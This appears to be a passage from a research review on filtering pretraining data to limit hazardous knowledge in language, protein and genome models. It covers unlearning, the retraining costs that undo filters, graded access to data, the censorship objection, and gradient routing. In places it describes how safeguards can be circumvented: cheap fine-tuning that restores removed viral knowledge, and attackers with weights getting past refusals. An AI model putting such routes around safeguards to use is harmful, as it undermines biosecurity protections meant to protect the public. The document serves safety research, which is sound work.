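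*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) measures how much a developer would have to remove to block a deduction. The researchers invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical details, and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. If Camila's husband is Xavier and Wyatt's father is Xavier, the rules imply that Wyatt is Camila's child. Even if a model forgets that Wyatt is Camila's child, anyone who gets the other two facts out of it can deduce the relationship.

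In one study, researchers took 55 target facts and looked for small sets of facts whose removal would make each target impossible to deduce. A set could contain more than ten facts, and over half the facts in their data had between 6 and 17 alternative sets. The researchers then tested four unlearning methods on four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. To succeed, a method had to remove at least 80% of the facts in one such set and keep at least 80% of all other facts. No method met both requirements. The best result kept 77% of the other facts when the goal was to remove a single target fact.

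Most of the damage was to related knowledge. On the two larger models, one of the better methods kept over 80% of the biographical details but only about 60% of the family relationships. A developer trying to remove a small part of biology would presumably have the same difficulty keeping closely related biology.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, ran a similar test on much newer models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using relationships between characters in the Harry Potter books. They chose the 100 facts with the most supporting routes, meaning chains of other facts that imply the target. They compared removing the target alone, removing it with all the supporting facts they had found, and removing it with a small selection that would interrupt every route they had found. The table gives their results for one common unlearning method:

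| Model | Facts removed | Routes weakened (0 = none, 1 = all broken) | Answers about nearby facts that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Target only | 0.55 | 88.8% |
| Gemma | Target and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0% |
| Gemma | Target and selected facts | 0.69 | 90.5% |
| Qwen | Target only | 0.80 | 88.5% |
| Qwen | Target and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 70.7% |
| Qwen | Target and selected facts | 0.93 | 74.5% |

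Gemma's perfect score is misleading because the method had broken the model, which also scored zero on a general reasoning test. Careful selection avoided this but left many of Gemma's routes usable. On Qwen, removing only the target had already weakened most of the routes, which suggests that the method also damaged the supporting facts.

Blocking deductions also became harder as the list of targets grew. On Qwen, the average score across five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest that their search may have missed more of the ways to deduce the additional targets. A developer removing a whole subject would need to block the deduction of far more than 200 facts.

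Both studies measured whether the premises survived but did not test whether the model itself combined them. They also edited trained models, which can cause damage that leaving a document out of the training data would not. Their main lesson for filtering is that blocking one conclusion may require removing many facts that are harmless and useful elsewhere, and that the developer must know every way to infer it.

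Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them another chance to reconstruct missing information. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore broadens the goal of unlearning in such models to removing the forgotten data's influence from the written reasoning as well as the final answer.

### Whether approved documents can add up to a hazard

Casper and colleagues consider it an open problem whether approved data can produce unsafe capabilities. They want to know how much innocuous data this would take, how good the data would have to be, and how the answer changes as models grow. They think the experiments most relevant to risk are those on frontier models with realistic changes to the training data.

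Nobody seems to have tested whether a model can infer a missing fact from documents that a filter rightly kept. O'Brien, Chen, Shilov and Roland (each with colleagues), Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi all trained language models on filtered text, but none of them ran this test. It would be difficult because the researchers would have to be sure that no document in a corpus of hundreds of millions stated the fact. Otherwise, they could not tell whether the model had inferred the fact or learned it from a document the filter missed.

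The results from O'Brien and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. Their weakly filtered model was still trained on a good deal of ordinary biology, but it did little better than guessing on the fill-in questions. It should have scored higher if ordinary biology implied the missing answers and a model of that size could work them out. However, many of the questions may concern specific findings that nobody could deduce, and even the unfiltered model got most of the questions wrong.

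According to Casper and colleagues, research so far suggests that filtering out an entire field of science or engineering can produce a durable safeguard, while filtering out a niche topic does not. One possible explanation is that the model infers the niche topic from the rest of its field, which remains in the corpus. A simpler one is that a model that already knows the field has little left to learn when someone later trains it on the topic.

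### Learning from the few documents a filter misses

Real filters also miss hazardous documents. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size, but they worry that it might narrow again at some larger size, which they call "U-shaped" scaling. A very capable model could learn the subject from a handful of missed documents, or from a few examples that a search tool supplies.

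The studies of scale so far stop at 5 billion parameters and do not show such a reversal. Rathi and Radford call for tests beyond 7 billion. The existing studies mainly measured how well models predicted, on average, text about the removed subject. That average could hide the problem, since a model might learn one important fact from a document the filter missed while its predictions across the subject barely improved.

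The worry rests on how well models learn from little text, as GPT-2 did from the small amount of French in its training data. Rathi and Radford's tests with labelling errors also suggest that models can do this. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four inference tasks that Treutlein and colleagues gave to both. On three, it was no better at the training exercise, so its advantage lay in drawing conclusions from the examples. However, the two models may have differed in design and in how OpenAI fine-tuned them, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

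Wu and colleagues found that three of their four unlearning methods worked better on the larger models. They suggest that larger models better capture how facts are connected, so removing one fact also weakens those that imply it. If so, the connections that help a model deduce a missing fact may also make groups of related facts easier to remove together. This would help a developer who edits a finished model more than one who filters the data beforehand.

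No one knows how few documents would be enough. Treutlein and colleagues used about 5,000 examples per city but did not try to find the minimum. A filter that catches 95% of 100,000 hazardous documents also leaves 5,000, but these would cover many different facts and probably repeat each only a few times.

Rathi and Radford expect filtering to remain useful even if its benefit shrinks for large models. A model that has to work out a subject missing from its training data would need to reason about it at length in writing, giving a monitor more text in which to detect a dangerous request. This helps only where a company hosts the model itself.

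### From an inferred fact to a practical ability

Naming a hidden city is much easier than carrying out a complicated task. Treutlein and colleagues found a gap between describing and using hidden knowledge even in simple arithmetic. Their models could define many of the hidden functions, but beat the baseline by only 6% when applying one function to the output of another, even after training on similar combinations of other functions.

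Errors also accumulate. Suppose a task depends on ten unstated facts and a model infers each correctly 56% of the time, as with the cities. If the errors are independent, it will get all ten right about 0.3% of the time. At 95% per fact, it will do so about 60% of the time, so a moderate improvement in inference could greatly change what a model can do. This is only an illustration, because real errors are not independent and a user may be able to check some facts or look them up.

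Knowing what to look up takes expertise too. Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than non-experts at finding answers in their field, and think the same may be true of models. A filtered model with a search tool might then do worse than an unfiltered one with the same tool, even if every missing fact were online. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

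## Filtering data for protein and genome models

Some AI models learn from biological sequences instead of text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, and a genome is a much longer string of DNA letters. Protein and genome language models pick up which sequences work in nature by learning to predict hidden or upcoming letters in these strings. Researchers use them to predict the effects of mutations and to design new proteins.

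Filtering sequence data is simpler than filtering text because public databases usually record which organism a sequence came from. A developer can remove every entry from a species or virus family without guessing who might read it or why. Someone still has to decide which organisms to exclude, but can do so once per family instead of judging each document.

### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

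Evo 2 is a genome model trained on about 9 trillion DNA letters from across the living world. Anyone can download it, along with its training data. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues explain that the training data includes viruses that infect bacteria but not viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They left out the eukaryotic viruses because they did not want an openly shared model to spread the ability to manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease.

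The model predicted the excluded sequences poorly. Its scores for mutated proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well those proteins worked in laboratory tests, and when testers tried to make it produce such proteins, the results were effectively random. Nobody knows how much of this weakness the filter caused, because there is no matching model trained on unfiltered data. Brixi and colleagues also warn that further training for a particular task may get around the exclusion.

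The company EvolutionaryScale filtered the training data for its protein model ESM3-open as a precaution. According to the *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, it removed data related to viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. It also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that excluding the data noticeably reduced the model's performance on virus-related tests.

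Other developers have kept viruses in their training data. *Protein Set Transformer* describes a model built to study viruses. The model's developers judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in its training data infect humans. This small share is only weakly reassuring, because in an experiment described below, removing about 0.1% of the data had a measurable effect.

*Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* also kept human pathogens in its training data. It argues that its models are much less risky than Evo because they predict single hidden positions and summarise sequences rather than write new ones. This limits one kind of misuse, but Bloomfield and colleagues are concerned about some kinds of prediction as well as generation.

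Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, one of Bloomfield's co-authors, says in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that there is no expert-backed guidance on which data poses meaningful risks. So some developers make their best guess and voluntarily leave out viral data.

### An experiment with nested lists

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues published the comparison that Evo 2 lacked. They trained models from scratch using the design of ESM-2, a widely used protein model, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their data came from a public database with about 50 million entries, each standing for a cluster of similar proteins. They made four filtered versions, each of which also removed everything that the narrower ones did:

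| Proteins removed | Share of entries removed |
|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 0.88% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect eukaryotes | 0.26% |
| Proteins from virus families that infect humans | 0.11% |

They trained the largest size only on the unfiltered data and the two most heavily filtered versions.

The researchers tested the models in three ways. In the first test, the models predicted hidden amino acids. In the second, they ranked mutated versions of a protein by how well each should work. The researchers compared this ranking with laboratory measurements using rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. In the third, the models predicted which parts that are far apart on a protein's chain touch once it has folded.

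Filtering made models of every size worse at predicting hidden amino acids in viral proteins. On the mutation test, the drop for viral proteins was statistically significant only at the two largest sizes. Removing all viral proteins from the training data lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average rank correlation on viral proteins by 0.124. On the folding test, the same model's precision fell by 2.8 percentage points for viral proteins and rose by 0.6 for others. Filtering left the other scores on non-viral proteins almost unchanged.

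The effect of filtering grew with model size, as it did in language models. Between the smallest and largest sizes, rank correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered model but only 0.071 for the model trained without viral proteins. The filtered model therefore kept 36% of the gain from scaling up on viral proteins, compared with 99% on non-viral proteins. The 36% is rough (95% range 13% to 60%) because the test had only 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins.

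Filtering a small part of the data produced most of the effect. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but raised prediction error on viral proteins only about 1.6 times as much. Still, the broadest filter did little harm to predictions about other proteins, so a developer who doesn't need the model for virology loses little by choosing it.

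Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and data, so differences between sizes are less certain. They also used a single model design, which is relatively poor at viral proteins even without filtering.

### Most of the loss was in one virus family

The drop averaged 0.124 but varied widely between viruses. Among families with at least 20 test sequences, retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's lost ability to predict hidden amino acids. On the mutation test, the correlation for retroviruses fell by 0.342, and this was the only family for which the researchers could be confident of any drop.

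Only six of the 31 sets of measurements were on retroviruses, but they accounted for more than half of the total drop. The average drop across the other 25 was about 0.07. For the family that includes influenza, the change was close to zero.

This is probably because the unfiltered models were best at predicting retroviruses, so filtering could remove more ability there. Across virus families, filtering tended to reduce performance more on those that the unfiltered model predicted well. A filter can't remove an ability that the model would never have acquired, so a negligible drop may mean that there was little to remove. Filtering may not have an equally small effect on a model that is better at viruses.

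### How cheaply further training undid the filter

Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all of the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size, reaching just under $80 at 3 billion parameters. The retrained models became slightly worse at non-viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering can selectively suppress an ability but isn't a robust safeguard by itself.

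The share of the original training data needed to restore the prediction of hidden amino acids grew with model size, contrary to what Maiwald and colleagues had expected and to what Rathi and Radford found in language models. Larger models improved faster, but they also had more lost performance to recover, and the second effect was stronger. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, though it would have to rise far above $80 to deter a well-funded group.

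The $80 does not cover finding suitable data, but most relevant protein sequences are already public and labelled. The tests measured what the models could predict about viral proteins, and no benchmark yet links such scores to the ability to cause harm.

### What a list of organisms misses

Filtering data exactly according to a list can still leave related information behind. The database held about 1.9 million entries that closely resembled viral proteins but were not labeled viral, so a filter based only on that label keeps them. There were more than four times as many of these entries as viral ones.

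Some knowledge of proteins in general also carries over to viral proteins. At the two larger model sizes, filtering harmed predictions of how well a viral protein performs its function more than predictions of its stability. Maiwald and colleagues think the amount that carries over may depend on the type of prediction. This seems plausible because the same physics keeps proteins folded in viruses and in cells, while a protein's function may be specific to its virus.

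*Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that ESM3-open represents viral proteins differently from cellular ones, although it was trained without viral sequences. The model has learned what cellular proteins look like, so viral proteins stand out as unusual. Detecting that difference takes much less knowledge than understanding how a virus works. The researchers think the difference could help screen for viral sequences.

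The models inferred much less about one virus family from data on another. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some virus families from the 650-million-parameter model's training data, its predictions got worse mainly for those families. This is some of the more reassuring evidence available for developers worried that a model will reconstruct what a filter removed, though it comes from a fairly small model.

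Even a complete list of viruses may include harmless ones and leave out other hazards. The narrowest filter in the experiment removed whole families that contain a human-infecting virus, including any harmless members. Evo 2's developers were worried about human disease, but their rule also excluded viruses that infect only plants. A rule about viruses also doesn't remove data on dangerous bacteria or toxins, which is presumably why EvolutionaryScale used a second list.

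Filtering also disadvantages researchers who study viruses for legitimate purposes. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, which presents a model made for virology, attributes the limited use of general biological models in the field to both technical and biosafety challenges.

Lists also depend on good records. Maiwald and colleagues used export-control lists and American lists of dangerous agents to define a further group for testing, "pathogens of concern". They had to add nine listed entries that the automatic matching had missed, and remove one false match, by hand. They also added three viruses that cause human disease but had no human host on record. These errors are easier to find and correct than a text classifier's, because anyone can read the list.

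### Proposals for graded access to data

A developer's filter has little effect on people who can get the same data elsewhere. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose controlling some of the data itself, before it reaches AI developers. They sort it into five "Biosecurity Data Levels" according to what it might teach a model:

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
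| 0 | Anything not listed below (the vast majority of biological data) | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval for each use |
| 4 | Enhanced versions of such traits, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening beforehand |

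Two datasets about the same virus can belong to different levels. Its plain genetic sequence might be at level 1, and laboratory measurements of how well it spreads at level 3. Assigning levels to datasets reflects the actual hazard more closely than listing organisms does, but it requires someone to judge how hazardous each kind of data is, which a list avoids.

At the two highest levels, researchers would run their programs on the data inside a secure computing system, and only checked results could leave. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

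An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Scientists would classify their own data before collecting it, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Scientists could appeal the decision. The rules would also apply to privately funded laboratories.

Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for subjective decisions. They criticise dual-use research policies for asking scientists what is "reasonably anticipated", but they use the same phrase to define each of their own restricted levels. They answer that the board would turn the definitions into specific virus families, types of data and quantities. Experts would then make the difficult judgements once, when writing the rules, rather than for every dataset.

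The scheme also assumes that a model needs closely related data to acquire an ability, and that laboratory measurements matter more than sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revising if models can generalise well enough from such data. Maiwald and colleagues considered their results encouraging for data controls, because their models relied on data from each virus family to make predictions about that family. By the same reasoning, controlling data on one family would probably do little to limit predictions about others.

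The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not have prevented the easy recovery in the ESM-2 experiment, which used sequences that were already public. It could be more effective for laboratory measurements that nobody has made yet, which the proposal treats as the most worrying data. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a version published in *Science*, stresses that the restrictions should be narrow and that governments should reassess them regularly.

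NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) instead proposes graded access to the models, with criteria for judging whether a user is legitimate.

Restricting data could make models harder for outsiders to assess. The commentary *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily evaluate what a model might do when its training data is proprietary, state-controlled or otherwise inaccessible. Independent evaluators would presumably need access to the controlled data too.

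Another objection is that controls might delay work in an emergency. In the blog post *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia author praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the early days of COVID-19. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. This exemption would help once officials recognise the outbreak, but scientists may need to share data while they are still working out whether a few unusual cases are connected.

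## What filtering costs, and versions for different users

Removing viral proteins from a protein model's training data mainly hurts virologists. Filtering text similarly hurts people who work near the removed subject most, even when scores on tests of general ability barely change.

### Losses in neighbouring subjects

Chen and colleagues found that when a CBRN filter was too strict, the useful knowledge lost was mostly ordinary chemistry and biology. They therefore compared filters by how much CBRN knowledge each removed for a given loss in those two subjects. At the threshold they chose, that loss was not significant.

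In the medical experiments, biology was the nearest subject worth keeping. Rathi and Radford found that token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology exam questions but not on other sciences or the humanities. Glarou and Jaggi measured how improbable their models found the correct answers to exam questions. The table gives the change at their largest size, compared with an unfiltered model (higher is worse):

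| Method | Medicine | Biology | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 |
| Document filtering with suppression | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 |

Both kinds of filtering set medicine back about three times as much as biology, so token filtering removed more medicine but also did proportionately more damage to biology. Rathi and Radford had found a clearer advantage for token filtering. When they varied the share of text removed from 3% to 50%, token filtering consistently did less damage to biology for the same damage to medicine. Glarou and Jaggi tried only one setting at each size, which is too little to overturn that result, but the advantage may be smaller than it first appeared. Suppression had the best ratio in the table, at about seven to one.

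Some of the loss may be unavoidable. When Shilov and colleagues removed only the biology articles from their Wikipedia training data, their model became worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment, even though it still trained on every article about those subjects. It became slightly better at culture, history and geography, because the saved computation went to training on them. An average over all subjects could therefore hide a loss in a few.

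Exam questions also reveal little about what a working specialist would lose. A hepatitis researcher might notice the loss of the hepatitis B papers that O'Brien and colleagues' filter discarded, but a general test with a few biology questions probably would not detect it.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls changing pretraining data an effective way to limit dual-use knowledge, but warns that the experiments can be expensive and error-prone for developers, with slow feedback.

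### Whether large models should train on everything

Most developers already discard much of the web text they collect because they consider it low-quality. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether this helps when computing power is plentiful. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. They then trained models of several sizes on each version, in some cases for many passes over the same text.

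The smallest models did better on most of the filtered versions, no matter how long they trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. Large models even benefited from extra pages with their words shuffled into random order.

The researchers estimate that for a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, training without a filter would become the better choice at around 10^30 operations. That is about 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs, though they also cite a forecast that runs will reach 10^29 by 2030.

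This is weak evidence about how much a hazard filter harms a model, because the quality filters discarded at least half of the text, while O'Brien and colleagues' strictest filter removed less than a tenth of the documents. Removing so little should hardly affect the model's general ability, though it can still affect its ability in the subjects those documents cover.

The result matters more for what a hazard filter misses. Developers remove low-quality text because they think models learn too little from it, but they remove hazardous text to keep models from learning what it contains. If a large model can learn from shuffled words, it can probably learn something from a garbled or partial copy of a hazardous document. A quality filter that discards 98% of a crawl presumably also discards some hazardous pages by accident, and a developer who stopped using it would have to scan nearly 50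 times as much text for hazards.

### Whether a model must know harmful material to handle it well

Another objection to filtering is that ignorance makes a model behave worse. The evidence comes mainly from toxic text, such as abuse and slurs. O'Brien and colleagues discuss 2025 experiments by Li and colleagues and by Maini and colleagues on models trained with toxic and other harmful text removed. Both teams then gave their models safety training. The filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. Both teams suggested that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. Rathi and Radford describe related findings that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising it.

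O'Brien and colleagues reply that this applies to tendencies, such as rudeness, but not to precise facts. The distinction fits the results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them. For a better test, one team could filter the same corpus once for toxicity and once for a scientific subject, train a model on each version, and then give both models the same safety training.

Rathi and Radford tested part of the objection directly, by checking whether they could teach a model to refuse questions about a subject it had never learned. They trained their largest models to refuse common health questions and to answer ordinary requests normally, then tried new examples of both:

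- The model trained with medical words replaced by a placeholder refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.
- The model that saw medical words but never trained to predict them refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered model, and did not refuse ordinary requests.
- The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

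The researchers suspect that the token-filtered models learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. This is easier than recognising toxic text, which consists largely of familiar words used in a harmful way. The model trained on filtered documents may have been doubly disadvantaged, since it had seen many medical words in passing but had learned little medicine. This explanation is a guess that the researchers did not test.

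Separating familiar words from unfamiliar ones gives only coarse control. Rathi and Radford found that the filtered models' internal activity distinguished neurology from infectious disease less well than the unfiltered model's did. A developer could therefore teach a filtered model to refuse all medical questions, but might struggle to make it refuse one branch of medicine and discuss another.

### Which subjects suit filtering

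Casper and colleagues report that filtering works better on whole fields than on niche topics, but removing a whole field also does the most harm to its legitimate users. Filtering would best suit a subject that consists of precise facts, appears in recognisable documents and has few legitimate users outside institutions that could get the information another way. Parts of weapons science may fit that description, but virology as a whole does not, because vaccine researchers and hospital staff need it.

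Filtering is harder still in cybersecurity, because repairing a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as exploiting it. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones.

The subject also mixes facts with skill. A description of one particular flaw is a precise fact that a filter could remove. Recognising a new flaw depends more on understanding how programs work, which a model learns from ordinary code. A developer who wants a useful programming assistant would not remove that code.

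The experiments so far have not tried to separate attack from defence. Roland and colleagues removed all academic papers on cybersecurity, including those on defence, while keeping general code. They then measured how well the model predicted other papers in the field. A model could do badly on that test and still be good at finding flaws in software. The test also does not show whether knowledge of attack can be removed while keeping knowledge of defence.

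### The censorship objection

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a machine-learning conference paper, argue that researchers who make models safer are unintentionally building tools for censors. Nothing in a filter's design restricts it to weapons. The same method that removes virology from training data can remove history, so whoever defines unwanted material controls what the model learns.

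They acknowledge that societies disagree about the limits of free speech, so they define misuse narrowly. It covers uses that violate internationally recognised human rights, such as the right to access information, and uses that benefit a few powerful actors at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge the decision.

Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" information from training data and compile lists of politically sensitive keywords. The Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, has also been building a "mainstream values corpus" for training. Censorship can spread to models whose developers did not intend it. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models gave censored answers when users wrote in Simplified Chinese, and they attribute this to government influence over the text available in that language.

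Pretraining filters are in some ways inconvenient for censorship. According to the paper's comparison, they need the most computing power and expertise of the methods compared, and are harder to change than instructions or filters added to a finished model. To suppress recent news, a government would need a faster method than training a new model.

Filtering also suits censors, because the durability that safety researchers value would protect political omissions too. The paper describes a libertarian view in which jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", but a jailbreak can't extract a fact that the model never learned. A user who gets a refusal at least knows that someone has withheld an answer. A model that never learned about an event may give a vague or invented reply, and the user may not notice. However, a single news article in the prompt can supply a missing event, while a missing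 scientific field takes much more text to restore.

The authors do not want alignment research to stop, since models without safeguards can help criminals and harm vulnerable users. They propose that:

- developers disclose their training data and methods, at least to independent auditors
- researchers build tests that detect suppressed information without the developer's cooperation
- governments and companies keep enough competing models available for people to choose between them
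- schools and public campaigns teach users about the problem, and researchers discuss it honestly in their papers

The paper also considers two objections to its argument. Governments can censor AI without these methods, for instance by banning foreign models, and courts in liberal democracies limit what a state can order. The paper replies that protection by the courts depends on a strong rule of law, and that the US constitution might even protect a private company that manipulates its own model.

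Disclosure is the most relevant proposal for hazard filters, but a complete public list of what a filter removed for safety could also guide people to dangerous material. Auditors could examine the list in confidence while the developer published the general rules, so that outsiders could at least see whether the developer had begun to count political material as hazardous.

### Separate models for different users

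When a company filters its only public model, vaccine researchers lose the same knowledge as would-be attackers. Rathi and Radford suggest that the company could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to users it trusts. Some of the people who need the removed knowledge would then have access to it.

The company could build the trusted version from the filtered model instead of training it from scratch. Rathi and Radford found that most of the benefit of filtering comes early in training, so a developer could restore the removed material fairly efficiently. They expect this to remain quite expensive for an attacker. However, Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that a model may learn material less well after pretraining, so the trusted version might never match a model trained on everything from the start.

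Two versions may also be too few. A virologist doesn't need nuclear physics, and security engineers normally limit each person's access to what their task requires. If each group gets its own model, the cost grows with the number of groups. Roland and colleagues consider that cost prohibitive for the largest models, especially when some versions would have few users.

### Confining a subject to removable parameters

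Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, can produce several versions of a model from one training run. The developer trains on the hazardous material but steers what the model learns from it into a small set of parameters. Deleting those parameters should remove the hazardous knowledge and leave the rest of the model working.

Shilov and colleagues' version sets aside a small part of every layer of the network. In the Wikipedia experiment, training worked as follows:

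1. For an article labelled as biology, the procedure calculated the usual adjustments but applied only those to the reserved parameters.
2. For some of the other articles, it switched the reserved parameters off, so that the model learned to manage without them.
3. For the remaining articles, which might include mislabelled biology, it trained the whole model normally.
4. After training, the researchers set the reserved parameters to zero.

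For any given level of general knowledge, the resulting model had less knowledge of biology than a filtered one. It kept some of the medicine and chemistry that the stricter filter had removed, but training on general knowledge took 5% to 6% more computation. Restoring the biology took 92 million tokens of further training, the same as for the stricter filter.

The method is attractive mainly because it tolerates missed documents. Once the reserved parameters specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject tends to change mostly those parameters too. The researchers tested this by trying to remove Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount.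 A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. The unlabelled text also had less effect in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters, and two languages are much easier to tell apart than safe and dangerous biology.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects. They added a small module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code. Text on a subject always trained its module, but trained the shared parameters only about half the time. Removing all the modules, or all but one, left a model that performed much like one trained on correspondingly filtered data. Filtering would have required five training runs to produce the same five versions. When half of the training text had no labels, the compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. A lower ratio means more thorough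 removal.

Several modules can also work together, so four allow 16 combinations. Low-rank adapters, which are small add-ons trained separately on top of a filtered model, did about as well as the modules when used one at a time, but generally got worse in combination.

Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous subject cleanly from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. They also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Their test of whether someone could restore a subject used about half a million tokens, far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues' 300 million.

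*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports larger experiments, with models of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. These experiments added removable parts to already pretrained models to remove bad behaviour. The method therefore appears practical at that size, but no one has tested whether it can confine scientific knowledge during pretraining in models above 5 billion parameters.

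### Marking text instead of deleting it

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) argue that deletion is the wrong goal, because a model that has to refuse dangerous questions and answer similar harmless ones must be able to distinguish them. They further trained pretrained models on biology papers, placing a special mark before each sentence that a scoring method rated as hazardous. They then taught the models to answer hazardous questions when the mark was present and refuse them when it was absent. The company deploying the model never supplies the mark to the public.

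Their main model, which has 14 billion parameters, fell from 79% to 18% accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, presumably because a refusal counts as wrong. Its accuracy on general exams fell from 80% to 74%. Ordinary refusal training lowered the WMDP score to 2%, but it also lowered the general score to 48% because the model refused so many harmless questions. Across the five models they tested, the marked versions scored between 17% and 30% on WMDP.

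Legitimate users still lost some answers. When the main model had to write its own answers, it refused 88% of the hazardous questions and also 30% of ordinary virology questions. With refusal training alone, it refused 48% of virology questions. Typing the mark into a question did not unlock the hazardous answers.

The team also varied how many of the hazardous training answers were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge refused more selectively, though the correlation was moderate (0.54). By contrast, Rathi and Radford found that a model ignorant of medicine learned to refuse medical questions especially well. Their model only had to separate medicine from everything else, whereas Lee and colleagues' had to separate dangerous biology from closely related virology. A model may need knowledge of the subject only when the boundary it has to learn is narrow.

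Lee and colleagues did not compare marking with pretraining filtering. They also assume that the company keeps the weights private. Anyone who had the weights would have a model that contains the hazardous knowledge, so marking would not protect an open-weight release.

### When the hazard depends on the user

The approaches differ in what they can offer a trusted user and in what happens if an attacker has the weights of the public version:

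| Approach | What a vetted user gets | What the public gets | What an attacker with the public version's weights must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filtered model | The same gaps as everyone else | A filtered model | Find the missing material and train on it |
| Separate models | The full model | A filtered model | The same |
| Removable parameters | Modules for approved subjects | The model without those modules | The same, if the developer deleted the modules and did not just switch them off |
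| Marking | Possibly the marked knowledge, though nobody has tested this as a service | Refusals | Get past the refusals, since the knowledge is still there |

Maiwald and colleagues consider it an advantage of removable parameters over filtering that a company can produce a version for trusted users. The company can then choose who gets access, which a document filter cannot do. It can check someone's identity, employer and stated purpose, and can withdraw access later. This only works if the company keeps the full version on its own servers, because anyone with a leaked copy could use it without being vetted.

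Vetting has its own errors. It may deny access to a student or independent researcher who lacks credentials, and it may grant access to a well-credentialed professional who has bad intentions and is more likely to have the skill to act on them.

Granting access by subject also raises the problem of combinations again. A company might reasonably approve a user for virology and, months later, for another subject. If it judges each request separately, it could miss what the two modules make possible together, just as a filter can miss what two individually harmless documents reveal together.

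## Filters in released models and in official rules

Most of the filters described so far come from experiments, but developers also filter the data for models they release. In January 2026 Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading AI companies use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. The companies publish little about their filtering, so it is hard to tell whether the experimental results hold for released models.

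### The dispute over gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports in one sentence that OpenAI removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", from their training data by reusing the CBRN filters from its earlier model GPT-4o.

According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found that filtering biology data for gpt-oss was ineffective. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, yet the two models did about equally well on biology tests.

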